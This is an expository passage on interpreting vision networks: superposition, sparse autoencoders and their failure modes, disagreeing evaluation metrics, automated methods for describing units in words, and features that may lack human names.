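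Larger layers can fit many more directions with little overlap. A layer with n units can hold only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 832 units, the size of module 4e, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03 instead of 0.5.

Cars and dogs suit this arrangement because they interfere only if they appear at the same position in the same photograph, and most ImageNet photographs show one main object. If the explanation is right, InceptionV1 should have more trouble with a dog sitting in front of a car than with either alone. Olah and colleagues don't report such a test.

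### Sparse autoencoders

Olah and colleagues mention two possible remedies for polysemantic units. Researchers could train networks that don't form them, or "unfold" a finished network into purer features. Sparse autoencoders take the second approach. Like the later layer in the example, they recover features from a mixture, but they also have to learn the features' directions.

Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one position of an image. The autoencoder computes

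z = σ(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line turns x into a longer list, z, whose entries researchers call latents. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many latents to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent, plus the offset. In the basic version, training minimises

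‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large or numerous latents. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer latents and reconstructs x less accurately.

The penalty can push the autoencoder towards the right directions. In the three-feature example, an image with only feature B gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with a latent for B needs only that latent, with a value of 1. An autoencoder whose latents are aligned with the units needs two latents, with values of 0.5 and 0.87. These add up to 1.37, so the penalty is higher.

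The same penalty can also lead to mistakes. Suppose floppy ears and long muzzles always appear together, and their directions are at right angles. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for separate latents, but only 1.41 for a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions. Training therefore favours a "floppy ear and long muzzle" latent even if the network represents the two separately. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. In another, called feature splitting, one concept breaks up into several latents. In a third, called absorption, a general latent stays inactive in some cases that more specialised latents cover. For example, a "dog" latent might stay at zero for beagles because a "beagle" latent already covers them.

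Later versions control sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that the first few latents have to reconstruct the input without the others.

### Returning to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers, using two to eight times as many latents as there were units to describe. She found curve detectors that fill the gaps between the known units, and several cases where an autoencoder split a confusing unit into simpler parts. The researchers who catalogued those layers could not explain unit 44 of the second layer. Gorton found that it contributes to latents for brightness gradients at several angles, for contrasts between colours, and for edges. A unit in layer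 3b that responds to boundaries with fur on one side split into a latent for boundaries in general and another for furry boundaries at the same angle.

Gorton looked at photographs from ten evenly spaced levels of each latent's activation to avoid relying on the strongest examples. This partly addresses the worry that a name fits only the images that activate a unit most strongly.

Gorton's most detailed case is a "double curve" unit in 3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger sparsity penalty. The double-curve latent became weaker and the two single-curve latents became stronger. This would be expected if the unit stored two features in superposition, but it also means that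 whether the unit appeared to store one feature or two depended partly on the penalty Gorton chose. She describes the paper as a very early report and doesn't claim to show systematically that her examples are typical.

### Countries, crashes and birds

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 latents on CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP latent responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to car crashes, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal.

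The DINOv2 latent closest to CLIP's Brazil latent also responded to the pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned about countries from captions in a way that DINOv2, trained only on images, did not. This is plausible, since captions often name places. But a network can have a feature that its dictionary lacks, so failing to find a Brazil latent is only weak evidence that DINOv2 has no such feature.

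Their more important contribution is a procedure for testing latents by changing them. They encode a patch's activations, change one latent, and decode the result. They then add back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays unchanged. For example, if the latent for a bird's red breast has a value of 3 and its direction is d, setting the latent to zero turns x into x − 3d. The altered activations then go to the part of the system that names the bird or outlines the objects in the scene.

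Stevens and colleagues report that changing latents for a bird's markings changed the predicted species as expected, and that they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without changing the outlines of everything else in the scene. These experiments show that a latent's direction affects the output in a way that fits its name, but the network may not use that direction as a unit of its computation, since pushing activations along any direction that separates sand from other things could have a similar effect.

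In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) intervened similarly in LLaVA, a chat program that receives pictures through CLIP. They fixed one latent at a chosen value in every patch, without changing the language model. Whether the program's answers mentioned the latent's concept then depended on that value. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used latents to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture and CLIP mistakes the word for the picture's content.

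Interventions don't always have the intended effect. *From Activation to Intervention* raised or lowered latents and checked whether the monitored latent moved in the intended direction. For latents of single patches, it did so 64.4% of the time. Steering a latent for the whole image through the patch latents that supported it worked 87.0% of the time. A random change would presumably work about half the time, so single-patch latents in particular are far from reliable controls.

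### Do latents respond to one thing?

Pach and colleagues also tried to measure how focused each latent is. They used DINOv2 to judge how similar pairs of images were, then averaged the results, giving the most weight to pairs in which both images activated the latent strongly. A latent that responds only to close-ups of koalas scores near 1, while one that responds to phones and rulers scores much lower. In a study, 71 people compared the top images of two latents and chose the more focused set. Their choices matched the scores 79.0% of the time, but only 55.7% of the time when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart.

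In each CLIP layer tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. With one type of autoencoder, the best latents scored between 0.57 and 0.73, even when the dictionary had no more latents than the layer had units. Part of this gap probably comes from the measure. Most latents are exactly zero for most images, but the original units have nonzero values for every image, so nearly every pair of images counts towards a unit's score. The result also covers only the highest-scoring units and latents, not typical ones.

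Klotz and colleagues tested latents against labels written by people. They used a collection of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, they searched for up to three latents whose activity best matched the annotations, because an autoencoder may have split the attribute across several latents.

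A good match can be misleading, though. A latent for one species of woodpecker would match "striped belly" fairly well if that species made up many of the striped birds. The researchers therefore used an image-editing program to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a plain belly into a striped one on the same bird, and removed failed edits by hand. For the COCO scenes, they erased one kind of object and kept the rest. They then computed

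score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the average change in whether the latents for the added attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the corresponding change for the removed attribute. If the "striped" latents switch on in 60% of the pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The maximum is 2.

Larger dictionaries often didn't produce purer latents when Klotz and colleagues tried sizes from 128 to 4,096 on CLIP. With TopK autoencoders trained on the bird photographs, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four types of autoencoder, while the match held steady or improved. Matryoshka autoencoders kept improving up to 2,048 latents, although their scores were lower overall.

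A likely reason is that a larger dictionary has more latents that match an attribute for the wrong reason, like the woodpecker latent. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their method can test only annotated attributes, so it can't show whether the extra latents in a large dictionary respond selectively to something unlabeled.

### Scores that disagree

Checking latents against human labels is slow, so many papers rely on quicker measures, such as reconstruction error, sparsity or the similarity of a latent's top images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether these measures agree. They trained autoencoders in all 27 combinations of three autoencoder types, three networks and three sets of photographs. They also used the autointerpretability score, a measure borrowed from research on language models.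 A language model guesses what a latent responds to and predicts its activation on other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Three of the combinations show how badly the measures can disagree.

| Autoencoder, network and photographs | Variation reconstructed | Similarity of activating images | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, ViT, birds | 96% | 0.106 | 0.16 |
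| TopK, ViT, birds | 95% | 0.058 | 0.02 |
| Matching pursuit, DINOv2, ImageNet subset | 98% | 0.001 | 0.43 |

The first combination had the highest similarity score of all 27, and the third had the highest autointerpretability score. A paper that used only one of these measures could recommend either combination, depending on the measure. Across all 27, the two measures were not strongly correlated with each other or with any of the other measures. All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, so good reconstruction is little evidence that people can interpret the latents.

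The study has weaknesses. In the basic autoencoders, about half of the latents were active on a typical patch, so they were hardly sparse. The language model was given only captions of image patches, which may leave out the details that a latent responds to. In the survey that checked the autointerpretability score, 16 people judged two latents, and their scores correlated with the program's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The main comparison also uses averages over whole dictionaries, so it can't show whether two measures that rank autoencoders differently would still rate the same latents within an autoencoder as easiest to interpret. Despite these weaknesses, the results support Chiaburu and colleagues' conclusion that no single measure is enough.

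As a simpler check, Klotz and colleagues applied the measures to an untrained autoencoder and to random activations. The image-similarity score of Pach and colleagues, averaged over all latents, hardly changed, though Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that it was designed for single latents. Another common measure gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. The response to edited images fell to nearly zero for both the untrained autoencoder and the random activations, as it should.

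### Training the autoencoder twice

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often find different features. They should find the same ones if the network has a definite set of features and sparse autoencoders find them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting weights. With about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features appeared in both autoencoders.

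Comparing directions may not be the best test, because two latents can have similar directions and be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what the latents do in vision networks. Li trained five autoencoders for each of three settings and paired each sampled latent with the one in another dictionary whose direction fitted it best. Li then removed each latent of the pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. If the first change is δ₁ and the second is δ₂, the pair passes when

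‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25

For example, a second change in the same direction as the first but half as large just passes.

| Network and layer | Latents in the dictionary | Average number active on a patch | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
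| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the pairs, none passed, so the agreement isn't due to chance. But in the worst setting, removing a latent would usually have a different effect from removing the closest latent in a second dictionary. Feature splitting doesn't seem to be the main reason, because replacing a latent with a combination of several from the other dictionary only slightly increased the number that passed.

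In a preliminary run on layer 11 of DINOv2 with twice as many latents, 41% of the pairs passed, compared with 70% for the smaller dictionary. This fits the finding by Klotz and colleagues that larger dictionaries can be less reliable. But Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 photographs, and more data might make the results more stable.

### Random directions as a baseline

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether an autoencoder needs to learn its directions at all. It compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder keeps its random starting weights while the rest is trained. In a test of how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from just five latents, the partly random versions came within 3% to 8% of the fully trained ones. A version that allowed small adjustments to random decoder directions reconstructed the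 activations about as well as ordinary ReLU autoencoders, and sometimes better.

This seriously weakens such scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found a network's features. Among thousands of random directions, some will line up with almost any concept well enough to help a classifier.

The results from vision networks are more encouraging but incomplete. The untrained autoencoder that failed the image-editing test of Klotz and colleagues had learned nothing, so it was easier to beat than a partly trained one would have been. Li used autoencoders with random decoder directions, and no latent had the same effect as its match in one of them. But random directions would rarely coincide with learned ones anyway, so this control shows that the agreement between trained dictionaries is real, but not that people can interpret the latents they share.

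### How much of the criticism can defenders answer?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear when they retrained the autoencoder. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing the activations and preserving the network's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare, superficial patterns.

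Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features aren't just noise. Suppose a network represents something with two numbers, such as the horizontal and vertical tilt of an object. One autoencoder might learn "horizontal" and "vertical" latents, and another might learn two diagonal ones. None of the latents would match, yet both pairs would cover the same plane of directions. In experiments with artificial data, where the true features were known, autoencoders recovered such planes but learned different directions within them. Something similar could happen with curves, since their angles vary continuously and two autoencoders could divide the range at different places.

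This defence works better for the autoencoder as a whole than for the names of individual latents. If the directions within a plane are arbitrary, so is calling one of them a feature. Paulo and Belrose accept this and recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

Sparse autoencoders have a good record on that modest reading. In the blind comparison on ViT-B/16 described earlier, people found latents in every layer easier to interpret than units. Gorton's examples show that an autoencoder can separate patterns that a single unit mixes, and Stevens and colleagues' experiments show that changing a latent can have a specific and predictable effect. These findings don't depend on the dictionary being the only correct one.

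The stronger claim, that the latents are the network's own features, remains unproven. Superposition is a well-supported explanation of units like 4e:55, but the car circuit is one example from one network, and the two-unit calculation shows only that such storage is possible. Researchers can still gather good evidence about an individual latent, such as one labelled "floppy ear", by editing photographs, removing the latent, and retraining the autoencoder to see whether a latent with the same effects appears again.

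## How well can software describe a unit in words?

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of latents for a single layer, far more than people can name by hand. Network Dissection can only assign names from a prepared list, which is unlikely to include a description like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Since 2022, researchers have built programs that write their own descriptions. These are usually fluent whether or not they are right, so researchers also need ways to check them.

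### Likely for this unit, unlikely for others

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced a program called MILAN. They represented each unit by the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked, and paid people to describe what the regions had in common. The answers covered about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people per unit.

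The researchers trained two models on these answers. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the words d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use for other units. The table shows its effect for a unit that responds to dogs' snouts, with made-up probabilities and three values of λ.

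| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.20 | −0.74 | 1.10 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.02 | −1.39 | −0.60 | 2.53 |
| dog snout | 0.20 | 0.001 | −1.61 | −0.23 | 5.30 |
| wet snout of a spaniel | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −4.14 | 6.91 |

With λ = 0, the highest-scoring description is "animal", which would fit many other units equally well. With λ = 0.2, the value Hernandez and colleagues chose, it is "dog snout". With λ = 1, rarity counts for so much that the highest-scoring description is a phrase almost nobody would use for these images. Giving the second term its full weight also produced clumsy sentences, because that term penalises common words such as "the".

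To test MILAN, the researchers compared its descriptions with people's using BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks left out of its training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38. The captioning model without the second term scored 0.27 to 0.34, and Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN's mistakes included calling brass instruments noodle dishes and describing a unit for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes. For some units it gave only a vague phrase such as "similar color patterns".

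People wrote their descriptions after seeing the same 15 images, so a high score means that MILAN summarises those images much as a person would. The score gives little information about how the unit responds to other images. Hernandez and colleagues call these tests a sanity check rather than direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

Later programs use general-purpose models instead of a captioning model trained for the task. In Describe-and-Dissect, for example, one model captions the parts of images that strongly activate a unit, and a language model summarises the captions.

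### Matching pictures to a word list

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, needs no human descriptions. CLIP rates how well each word in a long list fits each image, and the program picks the word whose ratings best match the unit's activations. According to *LINE*, CLIP-Dissect makes this comparison with a softened version of MILAN's formula, and its default list is the 20,000 most common English words. Ke and colleagues used a similar approach to label units in the network trained on a child's video.

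The program takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to outline objects, but it still can't return a word that isn't on the list. Newer methods are more accurate, though researchers still use the basic idea when they have thousands of latents to name. CLIP represents words and images in the same space, so for an autoencoder trained on CLIP, a program can choose the word whose direction is closest to the latent's.

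Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, point out that the lists used to describe latents are often too limited to cover their variety. They use a larger list and also consider which latents are active on the same patches. If a latent is active only where the "turtle" latent is, it may represent a part of a turtle, such as its shell, or a particular species.

### Agents that run experiments

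MILAN and CLIP-Dissect both produce a description in one pass and never test it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that gives a language model that accepts images the same tools researchers use. MAIA can find the photographs that activate a unit most, generate new images, edit existing ones and summarise the results. It proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment and revises the hypothesis until it can answer the user's question. To test whether a unit detects snouts, for example, it could cover the snout in a photograph of a dog and check whether the activation drops.

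The project page for *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* describes one-pass labels as only hypotheses, based on a limited set of inputs and often imprecise. A later agent, presented in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), also tests its own conclusion. It generates new images, compares the model's scores on them with the scores its conclusion predicts, and starts another round of experiments if they differ. This agent investigates what a whole model relies on, such as the colour of a suit, rather than what a single unit responds to.

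Agents such as MAIA are expensive to run and sometimes return no description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran MAIA with the language model GPT-4o on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. The ResNet run cost about $65 and the transformer run about $116. On the first attempt, MAIA returned no description for about 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units. At these prices, describing every latent in one of the 24,576-entry dictionaries of Stevens and colleagues would cost roughly $16,000 to $29,000.

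In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work by selecting the few dozen latents that a task needs and having an agent name only those. They still recommend that a person check the names. Even if a latent's name is accurate, the classifier may use the latent for a bad reason, such as that it detects a background that happens to appear with one class.

### Three ways to score a description

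A description can fit all the images that activate a unit most strongly and still be wrong. Suppose a unit responds to the snout of any furry animal. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, 100 activate it, and the 15 that activate it most strongly all show a beagle's face on a lawn. Each description in the table fits all 15.

| Description | Photographs it fits | Of those, active | Generated images that activate the unit | Correlation with activity |
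|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.41 |
| dog on a lawn | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.38 |
| beagle's snout | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0.43 |
| dog's snout | 60 | 60 | 100% | 0.76 |
| furry animal's snout | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1.00 |

"Animal" is too broad, "beagle's snout" is too narrow, and "dog on a lawn" describes the top photographs rather than the pattern the unit responds to. Comparing these descriptions with human ones wouldn't reliably expose the mistakes, because people who saw only the same 15 photographs could make them too.

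Another way to score a description is to generate images from it and measure how strongly they activate the unit. The table assumes that the generated images resemble the photographs that the description fits. On this test, "animal" and "dog on a lawn" score lower than the correct description, but "beagle's snout" scores as well as the correct one, because the images generated from it don't show the foxes and bears that it leaves out.

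The last column measures how well a description predicts the unit's activations across the whole collection:

r = average of [(a − μ_a) / σ_a] × [(c − μ_c) / σ_c]

Here a is the unit's activation on a photograph, and c is 1 if the description fits the photograph and 0 if it doesn't. Each μ is an average and each σ is a standard deviation. The correlation r falls when the description fits photographs that leave the unit inactive, and when it doesn't fit photographs that activate the unit. The autointerpretability score that Chiaburu and colleagues examined is also a correlation of this kind.

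### How well descriptions predict activations

Correlation is the most informative of these scores, but calculating it requires someone to judge whether the description fits each photograph. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that paying three people to do this for one description and all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by showing two people 90 photographs per description. They chose mostly photographs that were likely to affect the result, such as ones that activated the unit strongly and seemed to fit the description. They then gave these photographs less weight to compensate for choosing them more often.

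The workers also made mistakes, judging about 13% of photographs wrongly. If a pattern appears in 10 of 1,000 photographs, a worker with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers therefore combined the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimate of how likely the description was to fit.

The researchers tested five methods on 100 random units from a late layer of each of the two networks. Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. It can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, but in this test it could use only one concept per unit. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16, while MAIA, Describe-and-Dissect and INVERT, which searches a list of class labels, each reached about 0.12. They left out MILAN because it had done worse than these methods in an automated version of the test, with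 correlations of 0.09 and 0.02 for the two networks.

Even the best method accounted for only about 4% of the variation in activations, a share found by squaring its correlation. No method could realistically score perfectly, because a yes-or-no description can't capture how strongly a unit responds, and the workers' remaining mistakes lower the scores further. But these limits apply to all five methods, and the agent that runs experiments did no better than much simpler programs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that the quality of these descriptions varies more from unit to unit.

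Some of the same researchers created CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, and the version of Linear Explanations they tested also relies on SigLIP. Linear Explanations still came first for both networks when they left SigLIP's estimates out of the ratings. Its predictions in the automated test improved further when it could use several concepts per unit, as one would expect if many units respond to more than one thing.

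### Proposing, drawing and revising

*LINE* describes a simpler loop than MAIA's. The loop starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model reads the names and their scores, then proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the program returns whichever concept scored highest overall.

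For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the best starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model's first proposal, "parallel bars", was already on the list, and its second, "flat surface", scored 0.11. The third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and none of the seven later proposals scored higher. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

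"Weightlifting" is a clear improvement on the class names, but it doesn't explain why the unit responds to pool tables. Perhaps the unit responds to something that gyms and games rooms share, or to two unrelated things. The researchers acknowledge that the search can focus on one promising explanation and miss a unit's other responses. The search also depends on the image generator, which had trouble with abstract proposals such as "weighted axis".

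The researchers scored LINE on CoSy, a benchmark that compares a unit's activations on images generated from its description with its activations on random photographs. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 means the description is no better than chance. LINE averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. LINE's largest lead over the next best method was 0.15 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.05 for networks trained on scenes. Describe-and-Dissect did worse, partly because of a bug that affected its results on transformers. It also relies heavily on cropped images, which the researchers blame for overly broad descriptions such as "various perched creatures".

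On average, 25% of LINE's final descriptions were new concepts proposed by the language model, and for one network the figure was 44%. These concepts beat ImageNet's 1,000 class names, but that is a small vocabulary, and a list of 20,000 words might have included them.

The CoSy benchmark also favours LINE, because LINE searches for concepts whose generated images activate the unit, and CoSy measures almost the same thing with the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's average AUC fell slightly, to 0.93. The researchers also measured correlation across real photographs, using SigLIP in place of human judges. LINE averaged 0.047, the best of the methods tested, but choosing the best of the ten starting names gave 0.045. Revising the names therefore produced concepts that activate the units more strongly, but barely improved the descriptions' fit across all photographs.

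These correlations are much lower than those of Oikarinen and colleagues. For CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of ResNet-50 before the class scores, their automated test gave about 0.19, and the other group's gave about 0.03. Comparisons within each paper are more trustworthy than comparisons between the two.

### Asking what a blank image shows

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, describe a latent without using any photographs. They use chat programs in which a network called a vision encoder turns images into activations for a language model. They give the encoder a blank white image and add the latent's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at every position. Then they ask the language model what it sees. If the latent represents branches, the model should describe branches even though the image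 is blank.

The researchers tested this on latents from the encoders of two such programs, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They compared it with the usual approach, which shows the language model the five photographs that activate the latent most, with heatmaps of where the latent was active. They also tested a combination, adding the direction while showing the model those photographs. The table gives the results on generated images, using the same measure as LINE's AUC.

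| What the language model received | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the latent's direction added | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Top five photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Top five photographs with the direction added | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The blank-image method was the weakest, but its descriptions were far better than those produced by adding random directions, so they do reflect the latent. The descriptions also improved with larger language models, which suggests that some of the errors come from the model that writes the description.

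The main advantage of a blank image is that it has no background or foreground to confuse the model. For one latent, the top photographs led the model to describe a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. With the blank image, it described a tangle of thin branches with small berries. Among the 300 InternVL3 latents for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most, 125 had a background description from the blank image but an animal description from the photographs with heatmaps. When the researchers hid the inactive parts of the photographs instead of using heatmaps, the number was only 19. They chose latents on which the methods disagreed, so these figures aren't overall error rates, but they show that a language model, like a person, can mistakenly name a unit after the most prominent object in its photographs.

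Written descriptions also make a dictionary searchable. Thasarathan and colleagues had found features for perspective that were active in DINOv2 but not in SigLIP. Ferrando and colleagues searched their descriptions of latents in Gemma 3's encoder, a version of SigLIP, and found some that seem to represent perspective and depth. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that some features once thought specific to DINOv2 may be more widespread.

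The researchers picked the best of the three descriptions for each Gemma 3 latent and discarded it if it scored poorly on overlap or on generated images. About 5,000 of the 7,690 latents that were ever active had a description that passed. For the remaining third, the language model may have missed a pattern that a person could name, the latent may respond to several unrelated things, or the pattern may be hard for anyone to put into words.

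## Do some features have no human name?

A program can fail to describe a unit even when the unit responds to one clear pattern. Calling such a pattern nameless could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

A pattern may have no single-word name in English but be easy to describe in a phrase, such as "beach volleyball" or "whiskers that point left". People may recognise a pattern from examples but struggle to describe it, much as most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find it. A pattern may make no sense to researchers until they have studied the unit for some time, as happened with high-low frequency detectors. A network may also respond to pixel changes too faint for people to see.

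An unlabelled unit isn't evidence for any of these, because it may respond to several unrelated things, or the list of concepts may be too short. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) gives the example of photographs of babies that a network had grouped together. Their most common ImageNet label was "bassinet", and ImageNet's list didn't include "baby". We therefore can't use the large numbers of unmatched units in earlier studies to work out how many features lack a name.

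### Recognising a pattern without describing it

Laina and colleagues measured how well people can learn a group of photographs from examples and, separately, how well words can convey the group. They used two networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. SeLa sorts photographs into groups as it learns. For MoCo, the researchers grouped photographs with similar activations after training. Each network gave 3,000 groups. These groups reflect many units at once, so the results don't apply directly to single units in a classifier. Researchers could run the same test on a single unit by grouping all the photographs that activate it above some threshold.

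To test learnability, the researchers showed each participant ten photographs from a group and asked which one of two new photographs belonged to it. To test describability, they replaced the ten photographs with a short description written by a person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tests. Participants could answer only one description question per group per day, so that they didn't learn the group from the questions.

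The researchers sorted the groups by purity, which measures how closely a group matches a single ImageNet label:

purity = 1 − H / log 1,000

H is the entropy of the labels in the group, −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), where each p is the share of photographs with one label. If every photograph shows a beagle, H is 0 and the purity is 1. If the group is half beagles and half bassets, H is log 2 and the purity is 0.90. A group spread evenly over 100 labels has a purity of 0.33. Low purity means only that the group's photographs are spread across many ImageNet categories. A group of blurry photographs would have low purity even if people could easily see what the photographs had in common.

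The table gives results for three of the seven purity ranges. In the last column, the wrong option came from the most similar other group instead of a random one.

| Group | From examples | From a description | From examples, similar wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 84.2% | 55.3% |
| SeLa, purity 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 94.3% | 71.8% |
| SeLa, purity 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 72.2% |
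| MoCo, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| MoCo, purity 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| MoCo, purity 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet categories | 99.0% | 95.6% | not given |

People seem able to recognise but not describe the patterns in MoCo's lowest-purity groups, since participants scored 11.5 points higher with examples than with descriptions. But for SeLa's lowest-purity groups, participants scored 12.4 points higher with descriptions. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can be clearer than a handful of photographs. Someone shown ten grainy pictures of different things may look for a shared object and not think of the grain.

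Even the MoCo result is weaker than it looks. A low score can mean that nobody could describe the group, or only that this description was poor. For the same MoCo groups, descriptions from a captioning program scored 83.7%, higher than the human ones, so different wording closes about half of the gap. Each purity range also included only ten groups per network, so a few unusual groups could account for much of the difference.

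In every other range, the two scores were within 3 points, and in some, descriptions did as well as examples or slightly better. For ImageNet's own categories, which all have names, examples did better by 3.4 points. One tested category was "admiral", a butterfly, so a name alone can mislead. The study therefore gives little evidence that patterns people can recognise but not describe are common. It does clearly show that people can recognise groups that match no ImageNet label, because participants scored over 96% from examples on groups with a purity between 0.5 and 0.6.

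Scores fell sharply when the wrong option came from a similar group. With 3,000 groups, three times the number of ImageNet labels, both networks had probably split many natural categories into several groups, so the most similar group often showed the same thing. Some of these groups differed in ways people could see. SeLa had separate groups for indoor and beach volleyball, and for close-up portraits and full-body views of snow leopards. In many other cases, participants could see the general theme but not what separated one group from the next. The test doesn't show whether those divisions were arbitrary or reflected differences that participants missed.

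The two networks' groupings resembled each other more than either resembled ImageNet's categories, although the networks had learned in different ways. This suggests that the groups weren't all arbitrary. Both networks tended to group dogs by fur, colour, pose, surroundings or activity rather than by breed. Most of these groups are easy to describe, for example as "dogs playing in the grass".

### A feature that took study to name

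*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen units in module 3a of InceptionV1 that respond to a contrast between fine and coarse detail. Researchers found them while working through the network's early layers. Nobody was looking for such a feature, and Olah and colleagues say that the units confused them at first.

All the dataset examples contained a change in detail, but someone looking at them could reasonably have called the units "boundary detectors" at first. The examples included the metal lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, often in front of a blurred background. The units also responded to the text of a watermark and to an MP3 player's brushed metal beside its shiny screen, so not every example contained the edge of an object.

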